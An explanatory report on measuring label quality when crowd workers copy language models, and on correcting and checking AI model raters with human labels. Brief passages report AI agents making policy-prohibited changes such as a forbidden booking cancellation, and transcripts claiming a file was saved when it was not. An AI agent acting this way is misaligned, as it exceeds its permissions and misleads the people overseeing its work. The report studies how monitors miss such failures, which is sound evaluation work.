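Published estimates of language model use by labellers range from almost none to more than 80%, largely because they count different things on different platforms. Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had paid crowd workers to write free text, 44 had observed model use. The figure was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, which suggests that some of the others had missed it. The usual signs were a typical AI writing style and unusually fast work, neither of which proves that a labeller used a model. Because the survey counted researchers who had noticed model use, it doesn't show how many labellers use models.

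The newest direct measurement is much lower. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) analyses the ChatGPT histories and Prolific records of 408 people who used ChatGPT at least weekly, covering 712,930 submissions from December 2022 to February 2026. The researchers found the chats that took place during each submission and had a language model judge whether ChatGPT had supplied any part of an answer. In a test on 100 submissions, its judgement matched a human reader's 88% of the time.

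ChatGPT helped with 1% of the submissions, and the rate did not rise over the three years. About 68% of the people used it at least once, but 21 of them accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. The published figures imply that even those 21 used it for only about one in 18 of their submissions.

The true rate could be higher, because about three-quarters of the participants also used other AI services, which the researchers couldn't see, and people who cheat often may be less willing to hand over their chats. It could also be lower, because the sample left out people who rarely use ChatGPT. Most importantly for buyers of labels, the records came from research studies on Prolific, and long labelling jobs may be more tempting to cheat on.

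About half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or other fixed-format answers. Most labels take this form, but Prolific's optional detector examines only open-ended answers. Researchers approved 99.6% of assisted submissions for payment, compared with 99.7% of the other submissions. Where the instructions clearly banned AI, they approved all 60 assisted submissions on which they made a payment decision. Payment decisions therefore did almost nothing to discourage model use.

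Self-reports give different numbers. In July 2026, Sehgal and colleagues asked about 500 Prolific workers directly whether they had ever used AI to help with a study, and 11% said yes. They asked another 2,000 only how many statements in a list were true, which concealed each person's answer to the sensitive one, and estimated 14% from the results. But 63% of a follow-up sample used ChatGPT weekly, and if 68% of those had used it on a study, the true figure would be at least 43%. The people who donated their histories had completed about 1,700 submissions each, so they'd had more opportunities than most to use it, but self-reports probably still miss much of the use. In an earlier survey of Prolific users described by Stanford GSB, about a third said they had used models for open-ended questions at least sometimes.

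Suspected use of language models can differ greatly between platforms. In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same five-minute survey on Prolific and Mechanical Turk. They flagged respondents who both copied the survey's text and pasted in text from elsewhere, pasted an answer to every open question, or admitted using AI. They flagged 8% of respondents on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk. Some of the Mechanical Turk respondents may not have been separate people, since 41% came from closely related internet addresses.

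Asking people not to use AI may help a little. Xu and Malkin asked 50 Prolific respondents not to use it and none was flagged, compared with four of 50 in the ordinary version, but that difference could be chance. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) cites an experiment in which up to 24% used a model despite such a request. On Mechanical Turk, at least 27% of respondents still seemed to use a model when copy and paste was disabled, and 29% gave useless answers such as "yes" to open questions.

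Fully automated respondents are a separate problem. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study that found little sign of them on most platforms but attributed 16% of responses on Mechanical Turk to chatbots. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* reports that 6% to 41% of participants failed its AI-detection tests, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. Some of the online failures were probably by humans, because people may pay less attention at home than in a laboratory.

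Evidence that labellers use language models in AI training work is mostly anecdotal. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported that several contractors had lost their jobs for doing so. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (2026), they had used AI on evaluation tasks, and internal rules prohibited ChatGPT, the writing tool Grammarly and AI detectors. The firings confirm that some labellers use AI in this work, but they don't show how common it is.

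### Checks that models pass

Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, had 124 people on Prolific look for errors in short, AI-written hotel advertisements. Each person got eight ordinary advertisements and two attention checks, each with an obvious error. One check described a hotel in Dubai with views across the Hudson River. Only 24% of people passed, although passing raised their pay from £8 to £12.60 an hour. The language models Gemma3 and o3-mini both passed.

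The same models were unreliable at the real task. o3-mini marked far too few errors, and Gemma3 marked too few of the claims that the hotel's description didn't support. The people's marks were also a poor standard for comparison, since company experts checked a sample and found that slightly over half pointed to no real error. A buyer who relied on the attention checks would have dismissed three-quarters of the people and kept anyone who pasted in o3-mini's answers. Newer models may find more of the subtle errors, which would improve the labels but make copying harder to notice.

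*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* notes that automated respondents can also pass the standard quality checks in surveys. Some newer checks still distinguish them from people. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a study by Çelebi and colleagues in which 98% of Prolific respondents passed a video-based attention check, but only 17% of AI agents did. A check like this shows that a person is present, but it doesn't stop that person from asking a chatbot about the next item.

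Ordinary checks may still catch some people who use models. Xu and Malkin's survey included a multiple-choice comprehension question that three leading chatbots answered correctly. Of the people flagged for model use, 67% got it right, compared with 91% of the others. Xu and Malkin suggest that the flagged people used a model for the writing and clicked carelessly through the rest. However, 41 of the 46 flagged people came from Mechanical Turk, compared with eight of the other 153, so the gap may largely be a difference between platforms.

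Buyers could also run several popular models on a pool of items with expert answers and use some of the items that the models get wrong as checks. If a model is right on only half of 20 such checks, a labeller who copies it will score about 10, while a person who is 90% accurate will average 18. These checks go out of date as models improve, so the buyer has to retest them. An item that models get wrong may also mislead careful people, who would then look like copiers.

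### Comparing labellers while holding the model's answer fixed

Basic peer prediction rewards labellers who all copy the same model, because their answers agree. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, designed a version that gives no credit for agreement that the model's answer already explains. It works as follows:

1. The requester has a language model answer some or all of the items.
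2. For each of these items that a labeller has answered, a program picks another labeller who answered the same item. If the two agree, the first labeller gains a point.
3. The program then picks a different item that the second labeller answered, and for which the model gave the same answer as before. If the second labeller's answer to this item matches the first labeller's answer to the original one, the first labeller loses a point.
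4. The program averages the results separately for each possible model answer, and weights each average by how common that answer is.

For items with two options, the expected score is

Σₖ P(Z = k) × [P(agree on the same item | Z = k) − P(agree on different items | Z = k)]

where Z is the model's answer.

Suppose labellers choose between answers A and B, and the model chooses each half the time. Among the items for which the model chooses A, two careful labellers both choose A on 60%, both choose B on 20%, and disagree on 20%, so each chooses A 70% of the time. They agree 80% of the time when compared on the same item and 58% of the time when compared on different items (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). The score is the difference, 22 points. A labeller who copies the model always chooses A on these items, so their rate of agreement with another labeller is the same in both comparisons and their score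 is zero.

| Pair of labellers | Agree on the same item | Agree on different items | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| One careful, one copying | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| Both copying | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| One careful, one guessing | 50% | 50% | 0 |

If the items for which the model chooses B mirror these, the overall scores are the same. A labeller who reads a random half of the items and copies the model's answers for the rest scores 11 when compared with careful people.

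The program has to draw the second item from those where the model gave the same answer. If it drew from the whole job, careful labellers and copiers would both agree across different items 50% of the time, and two copiers would score 50, higher than the 30 for two careful labellers.

When there are more than two options, the program first has to learn which answers agree. It treats two answers as agreeing if, given the model's answer, they occur together on the same item more often than chance would predict. On a five-point scale, "A is better" and "A is slightly better" might count as agreeing.

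### What the method assumes

The method assumes that items are similar to one another and that labellers judge them in similar ways. It also needs an assumption about the models. In its strong form, this is that a copied answer adds almost no information about the truth or about other copiers' answers once the requester knows its own model's answer. If this holds, no form of cheating can raise a labeller's expected score by more than a small amount.

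A weaker version is enough when the cheating is simple, meaning that labellers do some items honestly and copy or guess on the others. It requires that, among items with the same model answer, two careful labellers' answers are more closely related to each other than a copier's answers are to those of a careful labeller or another copier.

Zhang and colleagues tested these assumptions with five language models, using toxicity labels for 3,459 online comments and preference labels for 10,461 pairs of chatbot answers. The strong version failed because answers from two runs of the same model were still related after the researchers controlled for a third run. The weaker version generally held when the requester used the same model as the copiers.

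The method can fail if labellers copy from a different model than the one the requester uses to calculate the score. In the example, suppose the copiers' model chooses B on 20% of the items for which the requester's model chooses A, and careful people choose B on three-quarters of that 20%. A copier would then score 18 against a careful labeller, close to the 22 for honest work. If the requester doesn't know which model labellers are using, Zhang and colleagues suggest calculating the score with each likely model and taking the lowest result.

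### How well it finds copiers

Real datasets don't record who cheated, so the researchers replaced some of the original labellers with simulated cheaters. Some copied GPT-4, some guessed at random, and some usually gave the most common label. Each kind made up between 0% and 20% of the labellers. The table gives the chance that a randomly chosen original labeller scored higher than a randomly chosen cheater. Random scores would give 0.50.

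| Labels | Simple agreement | Dawid and Skene's method | Peer prediction without model answers | Model's answer held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hatefulness | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Offensiveness | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Toxicity | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Preferences | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

The gain was small on the first three kinds of label and large on preferences. The new method was also more reliable. In the worst tenth of the preference simulations, it scored 0.77 or less, while the other methods in the table scored 0.43 or less and so tended to rank cheaters above honest people. Older methods such as Dawid and Skene's worked well when there were few copiers or the copiers used different models, because the copiers then stood out from the other labellers. In most tests, the requester needed model answers to only half the items to beat ordinary peer prediction.

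The test conditions favoured the method, because the requester and the copiers both used GPT-4. Even so, a score of 0.85 means an honest labeller ranks below a cheater in 15% of comparisons, too often to justify removing people on this evidence alone. Some of the original labellers may have been cheating too, which would make the method look worse than it is.

The method may become less effective as models improve. Suppose careful people choose A on 95% of the items for which the model chooses A, and two of them agree on the same item 94% of the time. Their answers to different items would match 90.5% of the time, so honest work would score only the 3.5-point difference, instead of 22 points. Many more items would be needed to distinguish that score from zero. Zhang and colleagues also warn that if models become much better than people at a task, the method could reward mistakes that people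 share.

The method can't reliably detect labellers who form their own judgement and then blend it with the model's. For example, labellers might mark a comment as toxic whenever they think it is toxic or the model labels it toxic. Zhang and colleagues prove that such blending can score higher than honest work. They regard it as complicated and unrealistic, but a milder form seems natural. Someone who reads both answers, has trouble deciding and accepts the chatbot's choice is also blending their own judgement with the chatbot's, and may not think of it as cheating.

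### When labellers review a model's suggestions

Many buyers give labellers a model's suggested labels and ask them to correct the mistakes. This practice, called pre-annotation, can save a lot of time. But it makes overall accuracy a poor measure of the labeller, since someone who accepts every suggestion is as accurate as the model.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants each checked ten greenhouse-gas figures that AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. The researchers had written the suggested figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong. They counted only each participant's last seven answers, for which four of the suggested figures were wrong.

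Half the participants only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while the other half also had to enter the right one. The second group missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their accuracy was no lower (68%, compared with 66%). They seem to have demanded more evidence before objecting, and that caution may be bad for a buyer who hires reviewers to find mistakes. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the suggestions and another correct those that the first group rejects.

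The researchers also offered half the participants a £0.75 bonus for finishing in the most accurate 10%, but the offer had no meaningful effect. An average participant could expect only 7.5 pence from it, on top of £1.95 for the task, so this is weak evidence against larger bonuses with a clear target. The task may also have been too hard for extra effort to help much. Time spent was almost uncorrelated with accuracy, although a link appeared once the researchers allowed for age and other differences.

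People's opinions of AI made more difference. About 1,200 participants had completed a survey about their views on AI a week earlier, and those with more favourable views accepted more wrong suggestions. Sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures.

### Planting wrong suggestions

A buyer can test reviewers by deliberately changing some suggestions to wrong ones and counting how many they catch. The experiment shows that the result depends heavily on the type of error:

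| Planted error | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Misspelt number, such as two confused digits | 82% |
| Correct figure for the wrong year or category | 77% |
| Figure that breaks the task's definitions | 31% |

Planted misspelt numbers mainly test whether the reviewer looks at the table, while planted errors of definition test whether they understand the rules. If a buyer plants only misspelt numbers, but four in five of the model's real mistakes are errors of definition, these reviewers will score 82% on the checks but catch only about 41% of the real mistakes. The planted errors should therefore resemble the model's real mistakes. As with yes-or-no checks, the set of checks needs both right and wrong suggestions.

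It is less clear whether planted errors make reviewers more careful. Beck and colleagues randomly assigned people to see either three correct or three wrong suggestions first, and this had no meaningful effect on how they judged the next seven. But nobody told participants which suggestions were wrong, so many may not have noticed. Planted targets did help in Becker and colleagues' letter search, but participants there also received feedback. Beck and colleagues propose that future studies place manipulated items throughout a task and adapt the task to how reviewers respond.

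Reviewers can also ask a second model to check the first one's suggestions. This is fine if the buyer wants only correct figures, as long as it finds the planted errors. But planted errors can't show whether the reviewer formed an independent opinion, if that is what the buyer wants.

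## Measuring and correcting a model rater's errors

Many buyers let a model rater judge most of the work and use people only to check it. A labeller who fails too many checks can be replaced, but a model rater tends to make the same kinds of mistake across thousands of items, so buyers use the checks to measure its errors. People label a few hundred of the items the model has judged. From these labels, the buyer can estimate how often the model errs in each direction and correct figures such as the share of answers that are harmful or an AI system's success rate. The correction doesn't show which individual verdicts are wrong.

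### The standard correction

Suppose a model rater marks answers as harmful or harmless, and θ is the true share that are harmful. The rater flags harmful answers at a rate equal to its sensitivity, and wrongly flags harmless ones at a rate of 1 − specificity. The share it flags is therefore

observed rate = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Collecting the terms that contain θ gives

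observed rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × θ + (1 − specificity)

and solving for θ gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for using an imperfect screening test to estimate how common a disease is. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for model raters.

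If a rater with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8 flags 30% of 10,000 answers as harmful, the corrected rate of harmful answers is (0.3 + 0.8 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.8 − 1), or about 14%. With 1,429 harmful answers and 8,571 harmless ones, the rater would flag 1,286 harmful answers and 1,714 harmless ones, which adds up to the 3,000 flags observed and means that more than half of them are false alarms.

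With these error rates, the raw figure overstates the harmful share when fewer than two-thirds of the answers are harmful and understates it when more are. It also understates differences in that share. If a developer cuts the harmful share from 24% to 14%, the raw figure falls by only 7 points.

### Uncertainty in the error rates

The buyer has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a limited number of human labels. Suppose people label a random 200 of the 10,000 answers and find 29 harmful and 171 harmless. The specificity estimate of 80% has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points either way. The corrected harmful rate is 8% if the true specificity is 75%, and 20% if it is 85%.

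Lee and colleagues combine all the sources of uncertainty in one formula. Leaving out their adjustments for small samples, the variance of the corrected rate is

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

where p is the observed rate among n answers, q₁ is the sensitivity measured on m₁ harmful answers, and q₀ is the specificity measured on m₀ harmless ones. In the example, this gives a margin of 7.8 points, so the harmful share could be anywhere from about 6% to 22%. Nearly 90% of the variance comes from the specificity estimate, so running the model on another million answers would hardly help.

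If the buyer had ignored the model and counted the harmful answers among the 200, the margin would have been 4.9 points, so the correction made the estimate worse. Lee and colleagues calculate that, when sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least about 85% for the correction to do better than counting, even in the most favourable case, where half the answers are harmful. At 90%, the correction is better only when the true rate of harmful answers is between 17% and 83%. None of the seven model raters they tested on Chatbot Arena comparisons was accurate enough, although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

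The main advantage of the correction is that the buyer can reuse old labels. If the rater's error rates haven't changed since last month, the rates measured then can correct this month's total without new human work.

### Weak raters and unfamiliar items

The correction divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 1 for a perfect rater and 0 for one that guesses. If sensitivity is 55% and specificity is 50%, the divisor is 0.05, and an increase in the share of answers flagged from 52% to 53% raises the corrected rate from 40% to 60%. The formula can also give impossible results. With the original error rates, an observed rate of 18% produces a corrected rate of −3%.

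The other danger is that the error rates don't fit the new items, as when a buyer measures a rater's errors on one model's answers and uses them to correct another model's scores. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions, where Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate. Two model raters put Gemma behind by 12.7 and 11.5 points. Correcting both models' scores with shared error rates widened the gap to 33.0 and 21.8 points, and the confidence intervals firmly excluded the true difference. The raters' accuracy was close to chance on Gemma's answers but much higher on Qwen's. Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed the false confidence, but one of the resulting intervals ran from −64 to +53 points.

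Error rates can also depend on the length of the work. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, cite an earlier analysis of AI agents, models that carry out tasks through a series of actions. Three raters recognised 84% to 88% of successful runs among the shortest third, but only 18% to 48% among the longest third. The analysis doesn't show that length itself caused the difference, but the correction is affected either way. Suppose an agent succeeds on 60% of long tasks, and a rater with a specificity of 90% recognises 48% of those successes. If the buyer corrects the agent's score using the 88% sensitivity measured on short tasks, the estimated success rate is only 29%.

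### Prediction-powered inference

Buyers can avoid estimating sensitivity and specificity altogether. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start with the model's average over all the items and add the average difference between the human and model labels on a labelled sample:

estimate = model's average on all items + average of (human label − model label) on the sample

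Suppose the model flags 30% of all answers as harmful. In the labelled sample, it flags 28%, while people mark 13% as harmful. The model's rate is 15 points higher than the human rate in the sample, so subtracting 15 points from 30% gives an estimate of 15% for the whole set. This is higher than the 13% from the human labels alone because the model flags a slightly smaller share of the sample than of the whole set, which suggests that the sample happened to contain slightly fewer harmful answers.

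The method makes no assumption about the model's errors, but a poor model adds noise. *PPI++* (2023) points out that the original version can be less precise than the human labels alone, and introduces a tuning factor λ to prevent this:

estimate = human average on the sample + λ × (model's average on all items − model's average on the sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 leaves the model out. The best value depends on how closely the model's verdicts follow people's. In the example it is about 0.4, which gives an estimate of 13.8%.

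Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that even the original version has a smaller variance than the error-rate correction in large samples, when the labelled items are a random selection. They also show that the tuned version is as precise as any method can be without further assumptions. Their formulas give these margins for the worked example, with 200 labels and 10,000 model verdicts:

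| Method | Margin of error | What must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 4.9 points | Labelled items are a random sample of those being judged |
| Error-rate correction | 7.8 points | Sensitivity and specificity are the same on both sets of items |
| Prediction-powered inference | 5.6 points | Labelled items are a random sample of those being judged |
| Tuned version | 4.1 points | Labelled items are a random sample of those being judged |

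The 10,000 model verdicts are therefore useful, but they add only as much as about 78 extra human labels would.

The error-rate correction does better than prediction-powered inference if the share of harmful answers changes while the model's error rates stay the same. Suppose the labelled sample comes from an older batch in which half the answers were harmful. The model would have flagged 55% of that batch, so prediction-powered inference would subtract 5 points from the share flagged in the new batch and estimate that 25% of its answers are harmful, instead of 14%. The error-rate correction would still be right on average. But there is little reason to use the error-rate correction if a fresh random sample from the new batch is available.

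### Putting bounds on the error rates

A third approach, maximum likelihood, treats the harmful share, the sensitivity and the specificity as unknowns and finds the values that make all the human and model labels most likely. Without restrictions, it is as precise as the tuned prediction-powered method in large samples, but with few human labels it can produce implausible error rates.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) adds limits on the error rates and calls the result constrained maximum likelihood. The limits are ranges, calculated from the labelled sample, that should contain each true rate with 75% probability. For example, if a rater caught 18 of 20 harmful answers, the method restricts its sensitivity to between about 78% and 94%. It then searches for the most likely harmful share within these limits. More labels make the limits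 tighter.

The bounds make the estimate less variable, but they can bias it if they exclude the true error rates. When harmful answers are rare, a wrong bound on the false-alarm rate biases the estimate most, because a small error in that rate affects many harmless answers.

On two public datasets of toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, the method reduced mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with prediction-powered inference and similar methods. A version that groups items by the rater's confidence and sets separate bounds for each group reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. Squared error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of labels, so these reductions are similar to having up to about 10% and 43% more labels. The gains were largest when labels were scarce.

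These are the best results, so a typical buyer should expect less. The bounds and the estimate also come from the same human labels, and Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't cover this. The method is worth trying when each label is expensive, as with a doctor's review. When labels are plentiful, the tuned prediction-powered estimate is simpler and has no such bias.

### Raters of AI agents

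Agents are harder for model raters to judge because the record of a task can be long and may not show the outcome. In the November study *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) tested this on 2,160 simulated customer-service episodes in which agents handled airline and retail requests. The agents could change a database, for example by cancelling a booking, and a policy document set out when they were allowed to.

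Two people independently labelled 120 of the episodes without seeing any automatic score. They recorded whether the agent had handled the task correctly, followed the policy, and made the right decision about changing the database. They then discussed the episodes they disagreed on and settled on a final label for each.

A model rater, like a human labeller, can be consistent without being accurate. The main model rater, GPT-4.1-mini, read a transcript of each episode and gave the same verdict twice 98.2% of the time. But it agreed with the benchmark's own scoring, which compares the final database with the correct one, on only 56.2% of episodes. It passed 92% of the episodes that the benchmark failed.

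The human labels confirmed 11 episodes in which the agent had made a change that the policy prohibited. In one, the agent cancelled a reservation that it should have refused to cancel, and the conversation ended politely. Im ran several raters on the full transcripts, with and without the policy document:

| Rater | Prohibited changes passed (of 11) | Fully correct episodes failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
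| GPT-4.1-mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 0 | 40 |
| Rule-based check | 0 | 2 |
| Benchmark's scoring | 0 | 9 |

The policy made no real difference to the weaker model and led the stronger one to mark most of the good episodes as failures. The rule-based check only compared whether a change should have happened with whether one did. It caught all 11 prohibited changes but missed 29 of the 53 episodes in which people judged the agent's decision to be wrong. It doesn't check whether a permitted change was the right one, and someone has to specify in advance which requests call for a change.

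The published figures imply that GPT-4.1-mini passed about 97% of the episodes people judged correctly handled and 92% of those they judged wrongly handled. The divisor in the error-rate correction would be only about 0.04, so no realistic number of labels could make its corrected scores reliable. GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy passed about 77% and 30%, which gives a much more usable divisor of 0.47. Newer models may do better. Eleven prohibited changes are too few to measure a miss rate precisely, and one of the two annotators was Im, but the difference between the two models is large.

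Other studies have found much better agreement. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 matched a human on 96% of 941 decisions about an agent's work, and two runs of the model disagreed with the human about as often as with each other. The model was answering specific questions from a rubric, which is easier than deciding whether a whole episode was acceptable. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), agreement depended heavily on the question. Three people labelled each of 200 cases from coding agents, and model raters agreed well with them on narrow points, such as whether an agent had damaged its working environment. The models did worse at deciding whether the agent had followed its instructions, which required tracking its actions through long logs.

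*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that its best rater correctly judged 90.9% of runs by phone-operating agents. The rater's estimates of 24 agents' success rates had a correlation of 0.97 with the human ones. A rater can therefore rank agents of very different quality well but be too inaccurate to compare two similar ones.

Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, studied this harder comparison. Three model raters judged code fixes from 35 versions of a coding agent on 250 software problems, and Li compared their verdicts with the software's test results. The raters' verdicts gave 60 comparisons across 20 pairs of successive versions, and eight of these showed an improvement that the test results could not establish. The raters were also more likely to accept a failed fix if it came from a more capable agent, perhaps because its mistakes looked more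 convincing. Correcting the new version's score with error rates from the old one raised the average error in the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 points. Part of that increase may come from dividing noisy estimates by a small number.

Some of these errors come from missing evidence. A transcript may report that an agent saved a file when it didn't, and a rater that reads only the transcript can't check. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes raters that can open files, query databases or run code before they decide. The gains from such raters have been uneven, but the benchmarks used to measure those gains mostly tested preferences between answers, where checking evidence may matter less.

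### Why a vote among models adds little

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers with known preferences. The models were 91% to 93% accurate, and their majority vote was right only 93.3% of the time. If three raters are each right 92% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote is right 98% of the time. The models made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent raters would.

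Researchers summarise the loss as an effective number of raters:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where k is the number of raters and r is the average correlation between their errors. The three models' errors had a correlation of 0.56, so they provided about as much independent information as 1.4 raters. The models came from different companies, so a buyer can't solve the problem just by using several suppliers.

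*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on judging how pairs of sentences were related. Together, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.2 independent votes. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member, while independent raters with the same accuracy would have reached about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

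The correct answer in that study was the majority view of 100 people, who were divided on many of the items, so some of the models' "errors" may have been reasonable answers. People's errors were also correlated, but less so, with an effective number of 5.8.

More complex voting methods help little when raters share errors. Kohli found that Dawid and Skene's method and weighting votes by accuracy recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to those errors.

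Hossain and colleagues found that adding five weaker models to six leading ones raised the effective number of independent raters from 1.9 to 3.8. The larger panel's vote was right 91.5% of the time, slightly below the three best models. Adding raters whose errors are more independent helps little if they also make many more errors.

Counting each model's vote as separate evidence can also create false confidence. If ten models judge 100 pairs, the buyer has 100 observations, not 1,000. In up to 28% of the comparisons that Hossain and colleagues tested, one system seemed significantly better only when they counted every vote separately. A panel can still reduce random errors, but a buyer will usually learn more by spending the money on human labels for the best single rater.

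### Wrong or disputed human labels

The methods above all treat the human labels as correct, so any error in those labels passes into the corrected estimate. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are harmful and a model rater identifies them perfectly, but people mislabel 5% of both the harmful and the harmless answers. They will mark 140 answers as harmful, made up of 95 harmful ones and 45 harmless ones. The rater flags only 95 of these 140, so its sensitivity appears to be 68%. The correction therefore changes the rater's estimate from 10%, which was accurate, to 14%. Prediction-powered inference would also give 14% on average, because it too estimates how the labellers would have marked the whole set.

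To fix this, the buyer needs better labels, not just more of the same quality, and the way people produce them matters. Dietz (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, warns that people who see the model's verdict first tend to accept it, which makes the model look more accurate than it is. But people who work without help get tired, miss details and change their standards as they go.

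Dietz instead proposes that experts decide what a good answer should contain and a model searches the answers for it. An expert reads answers in random order, with the systems' names hidden, and notes the information that matters. The model turns each note into a precise question and shows which answers would satisfy it, so the expert can revise the wording before using it. The tool is a prototype, and Dietz doesn't report whether it produces more accurate labels. The model can also mismatch answers and questions, so people still need to check a sample of its matches.

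Some labels remain disputed even when people work carefully. In Im's study, the two annotators initially agreed in only 65% of episodes on whether the agent had followed the policy. They met to clarify the rule and labelled the episodes again, which raised agreement to 74%. On this question, no automatic method did better than marking every episode as compliant. Im therefore didn't rank the methods on policy compliance. Im also repeated the other comparisons using only labels on which the annotators had independently agreed, and the main conclusions held.

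When careful people disagree because of their values or tastes, forcing them to agree hides useful information. The buyer can instead define the target as the share of people who would call an answer harmful, and have several people label each sampled item. Prediction-powered inference still works if the average of their labels replaces the single human label.

*trajectory-judge* (2026) uses records of agents' work with deliberately inserted faults. Because the researchers know what is wrong with each record, they avoid some disputes about whether a rater is right. A rater that flags a clean record, for example, has raised a false alarm. However, the error rates measured this way can't be used to correct a total unless the planted faults resemble the real ones.

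### Choosing which items people label

The safest items for people to label are a random sample of those the model is judging. Labelling only items where the model is unsure or several models disagree would miss mistakes that the model makes confidently or that all the models make. It would also make the rater look worse than it is if the buyer treated those items as typical.

Check sets for human labellers often contain extra harmful items, but adding them can be wasteful when the aim is to correct a total. In the worked example, the main uncertainty is how often the model flags harmless answers, so making the 200 labelled answers half harmful and half harmless would raise the margin of the error-rate correction from 7.8 to 9.8 points. Extra harmful items are still useful if the buyer mainly wants to know how many harmful answers the rater misses.

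A buyer can label more of the uncertain items without biasing the total if every item has a known chance of selection. Ameur and colleagues use the estimate

average over all items of [m + (R/φ) × (Y − m)]

where m is the predicted chance that people would call the item harmful, φ is its chance of selection, and Y is the human label. R is 1 if people label the item and 0 if they don't. Dividing by φ makes each labelled item stand in for the similar items that nobody labelled.

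Suppose the model is unsure about 1,000 answers and confident about 9,000. The buyer gives each uncertain answer a 10% chance of selection and each confident one a 1% chance, which produces about 190 labels. Corrections then count 10 times for uncertain answers and 100 times for confident ones. A single mistake found among the confident answers can therefore move the estimate by up to a percentage point, so φ should not be too small.

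Ideally, an answer's chance of being sent to a person is proportional to √(m(1 − m)), where m is its probability of being harmful, subject to a minimum. An answer with a 50% chance of being harmful should be about 3.6 times as likely to be sent as one with a 2% chance. But the gains over simple random selection can be small. In one of Ameur and colleagues' simulations, the variance with random selection was only 7.7% above the best possible. A method that first learned which items were uncertain did no better than random selection with 20,000 items, but with 500,000 its variance was within 1.8% of the best possible.

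Selecting the human labels at random mattered far more. In a partly simulated comparison of four agents, the standard correction was wrong by up to 24.5 points and never ranked all four correctly in 250 attempts. Estimates based on randomly selected labels had a bias below 0.3 points, because the labels covered each agent's own work and so the estimates didn't depend on error rates measured elsewhere.

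Buyers should also decide how many labels to collect before they look at the results. If they keep checking and stop when the answer seems clear, ordinary confidence intervals are too narrow. In another simulation, Ameur and colleagues recalculated an ordinary 95% interval after every item, and it contained the true value at every check in only 53.5% of runs. They propose a wider interval that allows for repeated checking, and it contained the true value at every check in 99.5% of runs.

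To compare two versions of a system, people should label both versions' answers to the same tasks, so that differences in task difficulty cancel out. Li found that adding the model raters' verdicts to such a comparison narrowed the uncertainty interval by only 5% when people had labelled 80 tasks. Buyers making a close decision should therefore budget for all the human labels they need and expect the model's verdicts to add only a little precision.

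## Detecting changes in a model rater

Correcting for a model rater's errors works only while those errors stay the same. Suppose a model rater scores a chatbot's answers every day, and the average falls from 80 to 74 out of 100. The chatbot may have got worse, or the rater may have become stricter because someone updated its model or edited its prompt. A company that guesses wrong may withdraw a good chatbot or ignore a real decline.

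The company can't assume that the newer rater is more accurate. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested four successive releases of the MiniMax model as raters. None of their nine comparisons between consecutive releases showed a reliable gain in accuracy.

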